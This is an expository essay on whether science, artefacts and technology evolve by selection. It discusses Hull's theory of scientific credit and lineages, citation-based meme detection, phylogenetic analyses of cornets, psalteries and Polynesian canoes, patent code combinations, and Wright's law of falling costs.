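David Hull wanted to know who passes ideas to whom, and why. He studied the biologists who classify organisms, whose rival schools argued for decades about how to do it. They disagreed, for example, about crocodiles, which look more like lizards than birds but share a more recent ancestor with birds. Pheneticists grouped organisms by overall similarity, which tends to put crocodiles with lizards. Cladists grouped them only by common ancestry, which puts crocodiles with birds. Evolutionary taxonomists considered both ancestry and how much each group had changed, and kept crocodiles among the reptiles.

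Hull observed the dispute as an insider. He helped edit the journal *Systematic Zoology* for many years, and in 1984–85 he was president of the society that published it. His 1988 book, *Science as a Process*, combines a history of the dispute with data on the journal's most-cited papers, its editors, and citations in the leading cladistic texts.

*A Mechanism and Its Metaphysics* (Hull, 1988) summarizes the theory behind the book. The replicators are pieces of scientific content, such as problems, proposed solutions, methods and reports of data, which pass from person to person through speech, books and journals. The main interactors are scientists, because ideas interact with the world only when somebody tests them. Hull thinks historians should trace conceptual lineages, made up of ideas, separately from social lineages, made up of research groups.

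Hull's account of scientists' behavior starts from their wish for credit. They want others to use their work and acknowledge whose it is. To persuade others, they need support from earlier work, but they can get it only by citing that work, which makes their own look less original, so they trade credit for support. A graduate student's support is worth little at first compared with a famous scientist's, but students carry their supervisors' ideas to the next generation. Borrowing from Hamilton's work on kin selection, he calls success in getting one's ideas passed on, including through students and allies, "conceptual inclusive fitness".

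Scientists also form small groups to pool their skills. Members use one another's results without checking them and test only findings that threaten their own work. Hull expects ideas to change fastest when several such groups compete.

The data on classification fit this picture of alliances. Godfrey-Smith's 2010 obituary of Hull, *David Hull (1935–2010)*, describes how citations and refereeing revealed a split among the cladists in the 1980s. One faction, the pattern cladists, wanted to free their methods from any assumptions about how evolution works. *Cambio conceptual y evolución biológica* (Revista de la Universidad de México, 1995) notes that Hull defined research groups by social ties instead of shared beliefs, and that gaining control of a journal was one of their tactics. Citations show whose work people used, but not whether an idea spread because it was better or because its supporters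 ran the journal.

Farris (2018), in *Processed science*, calls Hull's history "heavily fictionalized" and accuses him of suppressing or altering information that reflected badly on the pheneticists. Farris was a leading cladist and has a stake in the matter, but the accusation matters because much of the evidence is one observer's narrative. Hull, in *Testing Philosophical Claims about Science*, complained that philosophers used episodes from science to illustrate their claims but not to test them. By that standard, the history of one field is a weak test of a theory of science, though it is a good source for one.

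### Scientists who change their minds

Hull's definition of selection raises a problem regardless of the quality of his data. He defines selection as a process in which some interactors multiply and others die out, making some replicators more common than others. If scientists are the interactors, an idea should spread because its supporters train more students or stay in science longer than its opponents.

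The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins acceptance because its opponents die and a new generation grows up with it. Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested this in 1978 on nineteenth-century British scientists and the theory of evolution. The few who still rejected evolution after 1869 were, on average, almost ten years older than those who had accepted it. But among the great majority who had accepted it by 1869, age was unrelated to how quickly they did. Most of the change therefore came from people who changed their minds within ten years of Darwin's book.

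A scientist can drop one theory and adopt another without any interactor dying out, whereas a moth can't turn dark during its lifetime. Hull could reply that books and articles are also interactors, which is how Bradie reads him, or that ideas compete inside a single mind. Either reply moves selection away from the careers and alliances he carefully documented.

In a 1988 reply, *Are Scientists Agents in Scientific Change?*, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes argued that Hull was working on two separate problems, explaining scientists' behaviour by their motives and small groups and identifying the parts of a selection process. She thought solving the first might do little to solve the second. That seems right, and it fits Godfrey-Smith's verdict that the analysis of credit may be the strongest part of Hull's book, while treating ideas as replicators had not been especially fruitful.

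### Words that last longer than ideas

For Hull, two versions of a theory belong to the same lineage if one descends from the other, however different they are. Suppose a scientist teaches a claim to a student, who changes it slightly and teaches it to someone else, and so on until the last person in the chain believes the opposite of the first. On Hull's view, they all belong to one lineage. Bradie finds it very hard to accept that the first and last scientists hold the same view, or even belong to the same tradition.

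The example is less damaging than it looks, because descendants can differ from their ancestors, as when pale moths produce a dark one. But it does mean a lineage can outlive the theory that founded it.

Fidelity is a bigger problem for Hull, partly because he found that members of a research group listed different principles when he asked what was fundamental to their programme. A group of biologists might all insist that every higher category must be "monophyletic" but mean quite different things by the word. The term "pangen" became "pangene" and then "gene", and scientists came to use it in ever more varied situations. Hull describes scientists as reluctant to change their terms but willing to change what they mean by them.

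If so, words are better replicators than the ideas they express. Mishler gives a reason in *Phylogenetic Analogies in the Conceptual Development of Science*, though he otherwise thinks Hull's approach is sound. Students have no direct access to the ideas in a teacher's brain, only to the teacher's writings, conversation and behaviour, so they must work out the ideas for themselves, much as Sperber says people do with culture in general.

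### Phrases and citations

Words are also much easier to count. In *Inheritance patterns in citation networks reveal scientific memes*, Kuhn, Perc and Helbing (2014) treated each paper as the offspring of the papers it cites, and looked for words and phrases it shares with them. They had 47.1 million publication records, but worked mainly with the titles and abstracts of almost half a million physics papers from 1893 to 2009.

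Their method compares two rates. The "sticking factor" is the share of papers that use a phrase among those that cite at least one paper containing it. The "sparking factor" is the share that use it among papers that cite no paper containing it. Dividing sticking by sparking gives the propagation score, P. The meme score, M, also takes into account f, the share of all papers that contain the phrase:

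M = f × P

Here are three invented phrases in a collection of 10,000 papers:

| Phrase | Sticking | Sparking | M | M, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "graphene" | 200 of 500 papers | 19 of 9,500 | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| "the" | 9,801 of 9,900 | 99 of 100 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| A phrase in two papers, one citing the other | 1 of 1 | 1 of 9,999 | 2.0 | 0.13 |

"The" appears everywhere, but papers that cite a paper containing it are no more likely to use it than other papers are. The third phrase scores high because of a single coincidence. To prevent this, Kuhn and colleagues add three imaginary papers that contain every phrase and cite nothing, and three that contain no phrases and cite everything. This hardly changes the scores of common phrases but sharply reduces those of rare ones.

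"Loop quantum cosmology", "unparticle" and "sonoluminescence" topped the real list. Two doctoral students in physics judged the top 150 phrases, mixed with 300 random ones of similar length. They agreed that 81% of the top phrases were important physics concepts, compared with 25% and 19% of two random sets. About 70% of the top ten phrases and 26% of the top hundred appeared in a list of physics terms from Wikipedia. When the researchers shuffled the texts among papers published at about the same time, the number of phrases with any score fell from about 1.4 million to 89,356.

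Rarer phrases tended to have higher propagation scores. *Big Missing Data* (2017) found the same pattern, and suggests that rare phrases carry more information.

The method is clearly good at finding physics concepts, but it is weaker evidence that papers inherit them. A physicist who works on graphene will use the word and cite other papers about graphene, so the choice of topic can explain both. Shuffling the texts doesn't rule this out, because it separates papers from their topics as well as from their citations. Many high-scoring phrases are chemical formulas, such as MgB₂. Anyone who writes about that compound will use the same formula, just as Facebook users from the same city added the same birthplace without copying one another. "Unparticle" is a better candidate for inheritance, because a physicist coined it in 2007 and many others are unlikely to have thought of it independently.

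A phrase can also spread while belief in the theory behind it declines, since a paper that refutes a theory has to name it. Citation networks may therefore show which topics grew, but we need to read the papers to find out which claims scientists accepted.

### Aimed guesses and blind mutations

Many people reject all these accounts because scientists aim at solutions, while mutations arise whether or not they are useful. For example, his colleague's death led Semmelweis to suspect the corpses, so his explanation wasn't a random guess.

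Campbell calls guesses "blind" if the right one is no more likely to come up when it is right than when it would be wrong, and if later guesses don't use the direction of earlier errors to correct them. Blind guesses don't have to be random or equally likely. A radar beam that sweeps the horizon in a fixed order is blind in this sense, because it doesn't turn towards a ship before detecting it. Campbell knew that people usually guess better than this. He argued that they do so with knowledge they already have from earlier blind trials, and that anyone who goes beyond existing knowledge has to guess blindly.

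A combination lock with three dials of ten digits shows what the definition includes. If the lock gives no feedback until it opens, someone working through the 1,000 combinations needs about 500 tries on average. If each dial clicks at the right digit, they can solve the dials one at a time, which takes an average of 16 or 17 tries. The guesses are still blind, and the improvement comes from keeping each success. If the lock also indicates whether the right digit is higher or lower, about nine tries are enough, but the later guesses are no longer blind.

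Campbell could answer that somebody once had to discover how to use such hints. This is plausible as an account of where the skill came from, but the person at the lock is still making directed guesses.

A more common reply is that aimed guesses must still pass tests. Semmelweis was also aiming at a solution when he suspected the priest, and he was wrong. This shows that science needs selection, but not that selection alone explains how knowledge grows, because good aim can make the candidates far more likely to include a right answer.

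Hull also points out that Darwin argued from animal breeding to natural selection. Breeders have intentions, so if intentions ruled out the comparison, Darwin's main argument would be a blunder. But breeders in Darwin's time could only choose among variants that arose anyway. The example shows that selection can be intentional but leaves open whether variation can be. Hull's example of genetic engineering is stronger. He expected that biologists would soon be able to produce any mutation they wanted, and doubted that his critics would then accept the analogy. Engineered genes can still compete and spread, so directed variation doesn't prevent selection.

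He also argues that scientists fail so often that aiming their attempts can't make much difference, but this doesn't follow. Someone who opens the lock on the ninth try has failed eight times, but is still doing more than fifty times better than someone who needs 500 tries.

The remaining difference is where improvement comes from. Mutations have no tendency to improve an organism, so selection has to account for nearly all adaptation. When a scientist improves a theory before teaching it, the improvement belongs in the Price equation's transmission term, like the changes that Nettle's singers made to songs. If she had thought of twenty versions and rejected nineteen, one could call that selection among her guesses, but such guesses seldom leave a record. Toulmin conceded that variation and selection are "coupled" in science, meaning that what makes people accept ideas also influences which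 ideas they propose. We don't know how much of the progress of science comes from proposing good ideas in the first place and how much comes from testing them.

### Ideas that disable criticism

The physicist David Deutsch accepts that people vary ideas on purpose, and makes this central to how memes differ from genes. In his 1994 essay *The Evolution of Culture*, he holds that genes and memes both contain information about how to cause complicated events, including their own copying. He calls this information "adaptation" in genes and "knowledge" in memes, though his later work uses "knowledge" for both. Something is adapted to causing an event if it does so more reliably than nearly all of its close variants. Knowledge in this sense needn't benefit the people who hold it, just as the t haplotype doesn't benefit the mice that carry it.

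A meme has to pass two kinds of selection. It must cause behaviour that passes it to other people, and each new holder must then choose to act on it rather than a variant. People can reject an idea just by thinking it through. Deutsch says we test thousands of ideas in imagination for every one we try in practice, though he gives no evidence for the number.

His book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), which contains a revised version of the essay, distinguishes two ways for a meme to last. "Rational" memes survive because people criticize them and still find them true or useful. "Anti-rational" memes survive by disabling their holders' ability to criticize them, such as by making people afraid or ashamed to doubt. A surgical technique may last because surgeons compare it with alternatives, while a doctrine that doubt is sinful discourages believers from comparing it with others. Deutsch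 thinks that anti-rational memes kept most past societies nearly unchanged, and that science depends on an unusual tradition of criticism.

The distinction is useful because it draws attention to what happens to people who question an idea. But many ideas probably survive in both ways. A school of classification can have good arguments and still use its control of a journal to penalize dissent, so it would be a mistake to sort whole theories into one group or the other.

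### Whether the accepted theories are true

Semmelweis's hand-washing worked, but many doctors rejected his explanation, and washing became standard only decades later, after the germ theory of disease was accepted. When ideas survive by being accepted, selection can evidently work against true ones for a long time.

Hull gives two reasons to expect it to favour truth eventually. The first is that errors harm the scientists who rely on them. He distinguishes "stealing", or taking credit for other people's work, from "lying", which includes careless work as well as fabrication. Stealing hurts one person, but a false result hurts everyone who builds on it, so scientists punish lying more severely. Few colleagues of the British psychologist Cyril Burt minded when they thought he had merely taken credit for his assistants' work. They became alarmed when it appeared that he had invented both the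 assistants and their data, because they had used those data themselves.

Hull's other reason is that laws of nature don't change, unlike the environments that organisms adapt to, so tests in successive generations can push theories in the same direction.

To show that scientists are mostly honest, he cites an official of the US National Institutes of Health who reported about 50 cases of serious fraud among 20,000 projects over five years, or 0.25%. The figure covers only detected fraud and excludes honest mistakes, which may matter more.

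How well use weeds out false claims depends on how often it exposes their errors. Suppose that 20 of 100 new claims are true. Each time somebody builds on a false claim, there is a 30% chance that the work fails and people drop the claim. For a true claim the chance is 5%, because experiments sometimes go wrong. After up to five uses each, about 15 true claims and 13 false ones remain. After up to ten, about 12 true claims and two false ones remain, so 84% of the accepted claims are true, but scientists have also discarded eight true ones. If false claims also had a 5% chance of failure, only 20% of the remaining claims would be true, however many times people had used them.

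Rewarding laboratories for publishing more can make their findings less reliable. In a 2016 computer model by Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath, new laboratories copied the methods of the laboratories that published most. Careful work took longer, so methods became sloppier and false findings more common, although no laboratory in the model cheated. Having laboratories repeat one another's studies slowed the decline but didn't stop it.

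## Cornets and Polynesian canoes: whether artefacts have lines of descent

The cladists in Hull's dispute wanted to group animals by ancestry, so they had to infer family trees from the features of living and fossil animals. Researchers have since tried the same methods on artefacts. Gray, Greenhill and Ross think this is a more productive way to apply Darwin's ideas to culture than arguing about memes, because things can descend from one another with changes even if their inheritance is nothing like a meme's.

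### From shared features to a tree

Platypuses, wombats and rabbits have hair, and crocodiles do not. Wombats and rabbits also give birth to live young. The simplest history is that hair arose once, in an ancestor of all three mammals, and live birth arose once, later, in an ancestor of the wombat and the rabbit. If we instead paired the rabbit with the platypus and the wombat with the crocodile, live birth must have arisen twice, or arisen once and disappeared twice. A common method called parsimony chooses the family tree that needs the fewest changes. For 36 objects there are more than 10⁴⁹ possible trees, so a computer program has to search for a good one without trying them all.

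Only new features are evidence of a close relationship. The crocodile and the platypus both lay eggs, but so did the common ancestor of all four animals, so egg-laying isn't evidence that those two are closely related.

The method also assumes that features pass mainly from parents to offspring. If platypuses could acquire live birth from rabbits, the program would lose its only evidence that the platypus branched off before the other two mammals split. Animals rarely acquire features from other species, but people who make things routinely copy features from one another's designs.

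### Copying among cornet makers

Niles Eldredge is a palaeontologist who studies trilobites, a group of extinct sea animals. He also owns more than 500 cornets, brass instruments similar to trumpets. *Material Cultural Evolution*, a 2004 interview by Barnet and Eldredge, describes how he chose 36 of them, coded 17 features such as the position of the bell (the flared end of the tube), and ran the data through the program he used for trilobites. In the resulting tree, many instruments branched off at once from a single line, which in animals would suggest a sudden burst of new species.

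Cornet makers left patents, advertisements and some serial numbers, so Eldredge could compare the tree with a written record. The record suggests that new features appeared on many models at once because makers copied one another.

The first valved cornets, from the 1820s, had Stölzel valves, in which air travels up or down inside the valve. In 1838 François Périnet patented a valve that air passes straight across. Around 1855 the Paris maker Antoine Courtois moved the bell from the right of the valves to the left, which gave players a better grip, and the change caught on almost immediately in Britain. Cheap cornets with Stölzel valves were still on sale, and makers moved the bell on those too. This produced all four combinations of valve and bell:

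| | Bell on the right | Bell on the left |
|---|---|---|
| Stölzel valves | From the 1820s | Cheap models, by the 1860s |
| Périnet valves | From the 1840s | From about 1855 |

If each change had happened only once and had passed only from a model to its successors, two changes to a cornet with Stölzel valves and a right-hand bell could have added at most two new combinations, for a total of three. A tree can include all four combinations only if some feature arose twice or disappeared and came back. With 17 features that have two forms each, a tree without such repeats allows at most 18 combinations, whereas free mixing allows 131,072. In their 2007 analysis, Eldredge and the biologist Ilya Tëmkin found that makers had mixed features almost freely.

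Makers also revived old designs. The shepherd's crook cornet, named for a deep bend in its tube, dominated the second half of the nineteenth century, nearly vanished around 1900, and is now on sale again. Someone who classified cornets by shape alone would place a modern one beside its Victorian models. Makers can bring back an old design by working from a surviving instrument, a catalogue or a patent drawing, whereas extinct animals don't return.

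Another difficulty is that some new parts aren't modified versions of old ones. Périnet's valve solved the same problem as Stölzel's in a different way, much as the transistor was an alternative to the vacuum tube. Florentine Besson's 1874 patent described a valve that combined elements of two earlier designs. By contrast, a mammal's tail can get longer or shorter over the generations only if its ancestors had tails.

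Tëmkin and Eldredge's final diagram of 39 cornets is a network with links between its branches. *Cornets* (2013), a blog post about evolutionary networks, explains how they made it. They built one tree by grouping instruments by overall similarity and others by parsimony, and used another program to suggest links between branches. They then drew those links on the first tree and kept only those supported by at least one feature in the parsimony trees. According to the post, nobody else could probably repeat this procedure.

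Eldredge also used patents, advertising and the known order of inventions to correct the programs' output. The resulting network is probably a fair summary of cornet history, but its agreement with the documents can't show that the method works. The failure of the first tree, which Eldredge built from the features of the instruments, is better evidence.

### A simpler instrument

The same 2007 paper had more success with the Baltic psaltery, a plucked string instrument played by Baltic, Finnic and Slavic peoples. It is simpler than a cornet, and its makers had fewer innovations to exchange. But even the best tree did not establish which group's instruments were closest to two medieval psalteries from Novgorod, in north-western Russia.

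Veloz, Tëmkin and Gabora (2012), in *A Conceptual Network-Based Approach to Inferring the Cultural Evolutionary History*, tried again with 15 instruments, including the two medieval ones. They coded 80 physical features and 20 symbolic or ritual ones, and linked each instrument to the one most like it. On physical features, the instruments mostly grouped by their makers' language family, although the Latvian and Lithuanian ones were scattered. On symbolic features, the instruments grouped more by geography. Veloz and colleagues suggest that masters taught construction to apprentices who spoke their language, while decorative designs spread to neighbours without affecting how people built the instrument.

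The medieval psalteries linked to the Baltic instruments when both sets of features had equal weight, but to the Finnic ones when symbolism had 75% of the weight. Veloz and colleagues find the second result intriguing because many Finnic people lived in medieval Novgorod, but we can't determine from the instruments alone which weighting is right. The frame of a psaltery and the symbols on it may have different histories, in which case no single tree could be correct for the whole instrument. *The uses and abuses of tree thinking in cultural evolution* sensibly advises researchers to draw on several kinds of evidence before deciding whether tree methods suit a case.

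### Canoes from eleven island groups

If parts of an artefact can have separate histories, they may also change at different speeds. Rogers and Ehrlich, in *Natural selection and cultural rates of change* (2008), looked for this difference in canoes from Fiji and ten Polynesian island groups. Settlers who shared one culture began to spread through this region 2,500 to 3,000 years ago, and their descendants lived in relative isolation. The data came from a survey of Pacific canoes that A. C. Haddon and James Hornell compiled from explorers' accounts and museum pieces and published in 1936–38.

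Rogers and Ehrlich recorded which of 134 canoe traits each island group had. They classed 96 as functional, such as the way builders attached an outrigger (a float beside the hull that steadies the canoe), and 38 as symbolic, such as carved figureheads. They calculated the distance between two island groups by dividing the number of traits that only one group had by the number that at least one had. If one group has 30 traits, another has 26, and they share 20, then they have 36 different traits between them. Only one group has 16 of these, so the distance is 16/36, or 0.44.

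Distances between island groups were larger for symbolic traits than for functional ones. To test whether chance could explain this, Rogers and Ehrlich randomly reassigned which traits counted as functional, and got a difference at least as large only 56 times in 10,000. The two sets of distances were also unrelated, so island groups with similar hulls and rigging didn't tend to have similar decoration.

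They concluded that functional traits had changed more slowly, probably because natural selection removed canoes with harmful changes. The French philosopher Alain had made a similar argument in 1908, writing that "it is the sea herself who fashions the boats", because every boat is a copy of another and a very bad one sinks before anyone can copy it.

Selection of this kind could be very strong. Simulations suggest that long voyages may have killed about half of those who set out. Suppose 50% of crews survive in a standard canoe and 40% in one with an altered hull, and that survivors replace lost canoes with more of their own type. If the two types are equally common at first, the altered hull falls to about 25% of canoes after five voyages.

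### Whether the difference in rates shows selection

It is plausible that the sea selected canoes, but the difference in rates is weak evidence for it, because Rogers and Ehrlich would have taken a difference in either direction as evidence of selection. If functional traits had changed faster, they could have concluded that selection was spreading useful new designs.

Rogers and Ehrlich also had no neutral standard of comparison. Biologists who look for selection on a gene can compare DNA changes that alter a protein with changes that don't, since selection has little effect on the latter. Decoration isn't neutral in this way. Rogers and Ehrlich suggest that islanders deliberately changed it to distinguish themselves from their neighbours. If so, decoration may have changed unusually fast while functional traits changed at an ordinary speed.

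Their measure also records how different the canoes ended up, not how often they changed. Builders on separate islands might have kept arriving at the same hull, which Sperber would call an attractor, because it suited the same waves and timber. The measured differences would then be small even after many changes.

Finally, builders could have kept good designs on purpose. Rogers and Ehrlich acknowledge that the slower change might reflect cultural selection, though they expect it to have worked in the same direction as natural selection. The difference affects what was selected, because under natural selection crews drown along with their canoes, while under cultural selection some designs go out of use without anyone dying.

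Beheim and Bell (2011), in *Inheritance, ecology and the evolution of the canoes of east Oceania*, cite J. R. Skoyles's published criticism that random processes, or directional ones other than selection, could also produce the difference. They asked instead what best predicts which canoe traits an island group has. They merged or dropped many of the original traits, leaving 65. They then compared 27 statistical models that used some combination of the order in which people settled the islands, local geography, and trade after settlement.

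Models that combined settlement with geography did best, with 99% of the total statistical weight when all traits were included. The top model, with 67%, used only the order of settlement and the type of island. None of the models explained decoration well, but this is weak evidence that decoration follows different rules, because the recoding had left only four decorative traits.

A trait was also less likely to be present on an island group if it was common in the region its settlers had come from, the opposite of what one would expect from faithful inheritance. Hawaii and New Zealand, at the end of the settlement sequence, had only 24 and 23 of the 65 traits, compared with 34 for Fiji. Beheim and Bell suggest that builders there no longer needed some of the old designs. New Zealand's trees were big enough for stable single-hulled canoes, so the Maori gave up outriggers and either dropped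 the words for outrigger parts or gave those words new uses. Haddon and Hornell describe plenty of canoe designs from both places, but later analyses focus on designs that spread across Polynesia and may under-represent those unique to Hawaii or New Zealand. That would make the canoes there appear to have fewer traits than they did.

Trade played almost no role in the models, although other evidence shows that it mattered. Fijians adopted a sailing rig from Micronesia for their great double canoe, which then became the basis for Tongan and Samoan canoes. Beheim and Bell accept that they may have missed this because of their sample and coding.

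The functional traits of Polynesian canoes seem to preserve some history. Rogers, Feldman and Ehrlich (2009), in *Inferring population histories using cultural data*, found signs of migration, exchange between islands, and a serial founder effect, in which each new settlement starts with only part of the variety of the one before. These signs were stronger in functional traits than in symbolic ones. Some archaeologists had expected the reverse, because useful features can arise independently in many places, while arbitrary decoration is less likely to. Decoration would have lost its traces of ancestry sooner if islanders kept changing it to distinguish themselves from one another.

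### Objects, designs and skills

All these studies coded finished objects. A canoe can't build another canoe, but it can still have replicates in Godfrey-Smith's sense. If a builder studies a neighbour's canoe and makes one like it, the first canoe is responsible for the likeness. Two cornets of the same model from one workshop, however, are alike because the workshop made both from the same plans and tools, so neither descends from the other. In manufacturing, the line of descent therefore runs mostly through designs.

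Descent also depends on skills passed between people. A craftsman who restored some of Eldredge's cornets had trained with a German firm, where he took five years to learn to make a trumpet from sheets of brass. Society Islanders hired canoe builders from the Tuamotus, so techniques could travel with people as well as with boats.

Wimsatt argues that culture has no clear counterpart to the genome. In mice, a change in the DNA of a sperm or egg can reach later generations, while a torn ear can't. With artefacts, people can copy a variation in the plan, in the way the thing is made, or in the finished object. A canoe builder might plan a narrower keel, tie a lashing differently out of habit, or patch a cracked hull with a plank, and an apprentice could pick up any of these.

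So we can't say in advance which of the three is the replicator. In Alain's example, the boat that others copy is also the one that sails, so it is both replicator and interactor. Hull allowed that organisms that reproduce asexually could also be both.

Selection doesn't require replicators, so it can work even if there is no fixed answer to what canoe builders copied. But unless we know whether they worked from plans, habits or old canoes, it is hard to say how faithful the copying was or where the changes came in.

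### Bacteria without a clean tree

Houkes cites Tëmkin and Eldredge for the view that borrowing makes the descent of artefacts different in principle from that of organisms, along with the reply that biology has similar complications. Bacteria, for example, reproduce by dividing but also acquire genes from distant relatives, including genes for antibiotic resistance. Trees built from different genes can therefore show different relationships among the same bacteria. Bacteria still evolve by natural selection, and each gene has its own line of descent even where the history of the whole organism is a network.

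The same reasoning works for the left-hand bell, which we can follow from Courtois to British makers and then to cheap cornets with old valves. The bell has a reasonably clear lineage, although the cornet as a whole doesn't. So the lack of a clean tree doesn't rule out evolution in artefacts, but "the cornet" may be too large a unit to trace.

How much of a lineage remains depends on how common borrowing is compared with ordinary inheritance. Suppose that each new cornet model takes one of its 17 features, chosen at random, from a rival's line. After 12 models, we would expect fewer than half of the features to come from the original line. If a bacterium with 4,000 genes had one of them, also chosen at random, replaced by a foreign gene every 1,000 divisions, it would take about 2.8 million divisions to lose half of its original genes. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a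 biologist can usefully speak of a strain of bacteria even though its members sometimes acquire foreign genes, while a historian of cornets may have to trace each part separately.

Bacteria also take up foreign genes whether or not the genes will be useful, and selection determines which of them last. Cornet makers, however, could see what was selling before they decided what to copy. Eldredge argues that designers often imagine a variant and select it in the same step. If so, a feature may spread among makers partly because they expect it to succeed, and a family tree or network of instruments can't distinguish the effect of that expectation from actual success with players.

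## Patents, falling costs and a wheel experiment: whether technological progress is evolution

It is hard to say whether a cornet from 1900 was better than one from 1850, but transistors and solar cells have clearly improved, because they do the same job for far less money. People often call this kind of progress technological evolution. The candidates for units of evolution are the designs, components and know-how that people copy, rather than progress itself, which is a trend in a population of technologies.

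As with Nettle's songs, we can't tell from the trend alone how costs fell. Suppose half of all lamps follow a design that costs $10 to make and half follow one that costs $6, for an average of $8. If the cheaper design grows to three quarters of the market, the average falls to $7. It also falls to $7 if the shares stay the same and each design becomes $1 cheaper to make. The first change is selection between designs, while the second belongs in the Price equation's transmission term.

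### New components and new combinations

The US Patent Office has to judge whether each invention is new, so its examiners label every patent with codes for the technologies that account for its novelty. There are about 161,000 codes, one of which covers the use of certain superconductors for measuring and testing. When examiners create a code, they also add it to any older patents it fits. In *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (2014), Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues treated the codes as components and studied how inventors combined them in patents from 1790 to 2010.

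Combinations have become more common. Nearly half of nineteenth-century patents had only one code, compared with about 12% now. Over the whole period, 77% of patents had at least two. Until about 1870 the numbers of patents, codes and combinations all grew exponentially, but then new codes became much rarer. Inventors had used about 150,000 codes by the late nineteenth century, not far short of today's total. However, the share of new patents with a combination of codes that no earlier patent had stayed at about 60% for two centuries.

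Inventors are unlikely to run out of combinations. With 161,000 codes, there are about 13 billion possible pairs and about 700 trillion groups of three. Most of these would be useless, and Youn and colleagues give exploding prosthetics and espresso-making toothbrushes as examples.

Some of the slowdown in new codes may come from the filing system. Early inventions need new categories, but once there are 150,000, examiners can probably describe most new inventions with existing ones. New combinations also do not always bring together different fields. Among patents with several codes, the share whose codes all came from one broad class was about half before 1930, fell to about 30% in the decades after the Second World War, and has since returned to about half. Even the patent for recombinant DNA, an undoubted breakthrough, had 20 of its 24 codes in a single class.

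Inventors use a few components and combinations far more than the rest, much as Facebook users copied a few wordings far more than others. The Yule process could explain most of the Facebook pattern, because older versions had a head start. But Youn and colleagues found hardly any relation between how long a code had existed and how often inventors used it. An early start is a poor explanation for the most popular components, so differences in usefulness may explain more of their popularity. The patents don't show such differences directly. Inventors may have reused a component because it worked well or because their industry was growing, and a patent doesn't show whether anybody made or bought the invention.

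### Arthur's theory of combination

The economist W. Brian Arthur built a theory of technology around combination. In a passage that Youn and colleagues quote, he and Wolfgang Polak wrote that people build new technologies "from components that previously exist", and that these technologies can become components of others. A laser, for instance, combines very reflective surfaces, a material that amplifies light and an energy source, and lasers later became components of printers and disc players.

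Arthur developed the theory in *The Nature of Technology* (2009). He argued that small modifications to existing designs can't explain radically new ones. The inventors of the jet engine, for example, combined compressors, turbines and combustion systems that already existed for other purposes, rather than gradually altering a piston engine. The stock of components also grows when people first learn to use a natural phenomenon, such as radioactivity or the reflection of radio waves.

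Most combinations are useless, so the theory must also explain which ones people keep. In a 2006 computer model by Arthur and Polak, a program joined simple logic circuits at random and kept the results that met a need from a list, such as adding two numbers. It eventually built quite complicated circuits, but only if the list also included simpler needs that intermediate circuits could meet.

Arthur's theory is mainly about where variants come from, and it makes components better candidates for units than whole machines. A jet engine has ancestors in several industries, so, like the cornet, it has no single line of descent. A compressor's line of descent is clearer. Compressors are also combinations of parts, but that needn't disqualify them as units, because Williams's definition of the gene doesn't fix a size either. By analogy, a technological unit would be whatever designers usually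 move from one machine to another in one piece. The patent codes are only a rough guide to these units, since they record what an examiner thought was new, not what the inventor borrowed and from where.

### Wright's law

Theodore Paul Wright reported in 1936 that the cost of building an aeroplane of a given design fell in a regular way as the total number built went up. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) summarizes his explanation, which was that workers gained experience with the process and materials and got better tools. Later researchers found similar curves for many other products. Wright's law is usually written as:

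cost = a·x^(−α)

Here x is cumulative output (the number of units made so far), a is the cost of the first unit, and the exponent α determines how fast costs fall. Whenever x doubles, cost is multiplied by 2^(−α). With a typical exponent of 0.32, that factor is 0.80, so the 200th unit costs 20% less than the 100th, and the 2,000th costs 20% less than the 1,000th. Each further 20% saving takes more production than the last. Halving the cost requires nearly nine times as much cumulative output, and the thousandth unit costs about 11% as much as the first.

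### A model of trial and selection

McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, derive such curves from a process that involves nothing but trial and selection. Their imaginary technology consists of components, each with its own cost. Changing one component affects others that depend on it, as a new engine might need new mounts and a different gearbox. The model repeats these steps:

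1. Pick a component at random.
2. Draw new random costs for it and for every component that depends on it.
3. Adopt the new costs if they add up to less than the old ones. Otherwise, keep the design as it was.

With only one component, the cost after t attempts is the lowest cost drawn so far. If every cost between 0 and 1 is equally likely, this averages 1/(1 + t), which is 0.1 after nine attempts and 0.01 after 99. Progress slows because improvements become rarer and smaller as the cost falls. When the cost is c, a new draw is lower with probability c and, if lower, saves c/2 on average, so the cost falls by about c²/2 per attempt.

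Progress is slower still when several components have to change together. Suppose that each component now costs 0.1. The chance that a random attempt lowers the total cost is 10% for one component, 2% for two and 0.45% for three. In general, the chance for d components is proportional to c^d, where c is the current cost. The average saving is proportional to c, so the rate of improvement is proportional to c^(d + 1). The cost therefore falls in proportion to t^(−1/d), where t is the number of attempts.

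If every change affects three components, the exponent is 1/3 and each doubling of attempts lowers the cost by about 21%, close to the typical figure for real products. In the long run, the exponent does not depend on the total number of components.

In general, α = 1/(γd*). Here γ measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of a single component. It equals 1 in the examples above and is higher if low costs are rarer. McNerney and colleagues call d* the design complexity. If every component affects the same number of components, counting itself, d* is that number. Otherwise the component that improves most slowly determines it. For example, any change to one part may alter at least four components, while every other part can improve through changes that affect at most two. With γ = 1, the cost then falls by only 16% per doubling in the long run, compared with 29% or more without that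 part.

Such a bottleneck also makes progress uneven. The other parts get cheaper until the bottleneck accounts for nearly all of the cost, and then the total barely changes except in rare, large drops. If several parts are equally slow to improve, their improvements come at different times and the total falls more smoothly.

### What a fitted curve leaves open

A product whose costs follow Wright's law needn't have improved in this way, because many processes can produce the same curve, including some in which output has no effect on cost. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) credits Devendra Sahal with pointing out in 1979 that Wright's law appears whenever cumulative output grows exponentially and cost falls exponentially with time. Suppose costs fall by 7% a year because of research done elsewhere, while cumulative output grows by 25% a year. Plotting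 cost against cumulative output gives an exponent of about 0.33, or a 20% fall per doubling, even though none of the fall came from experience making the product.

If output rose and fell sharply, one could distinguish the two explanations by checking whether cost followed output or time. But cumulative output adds up all past years, which smooths out most fluctuations, so forecasts based on output and on time are usually similar. Falling costs can also raise output, because people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper.

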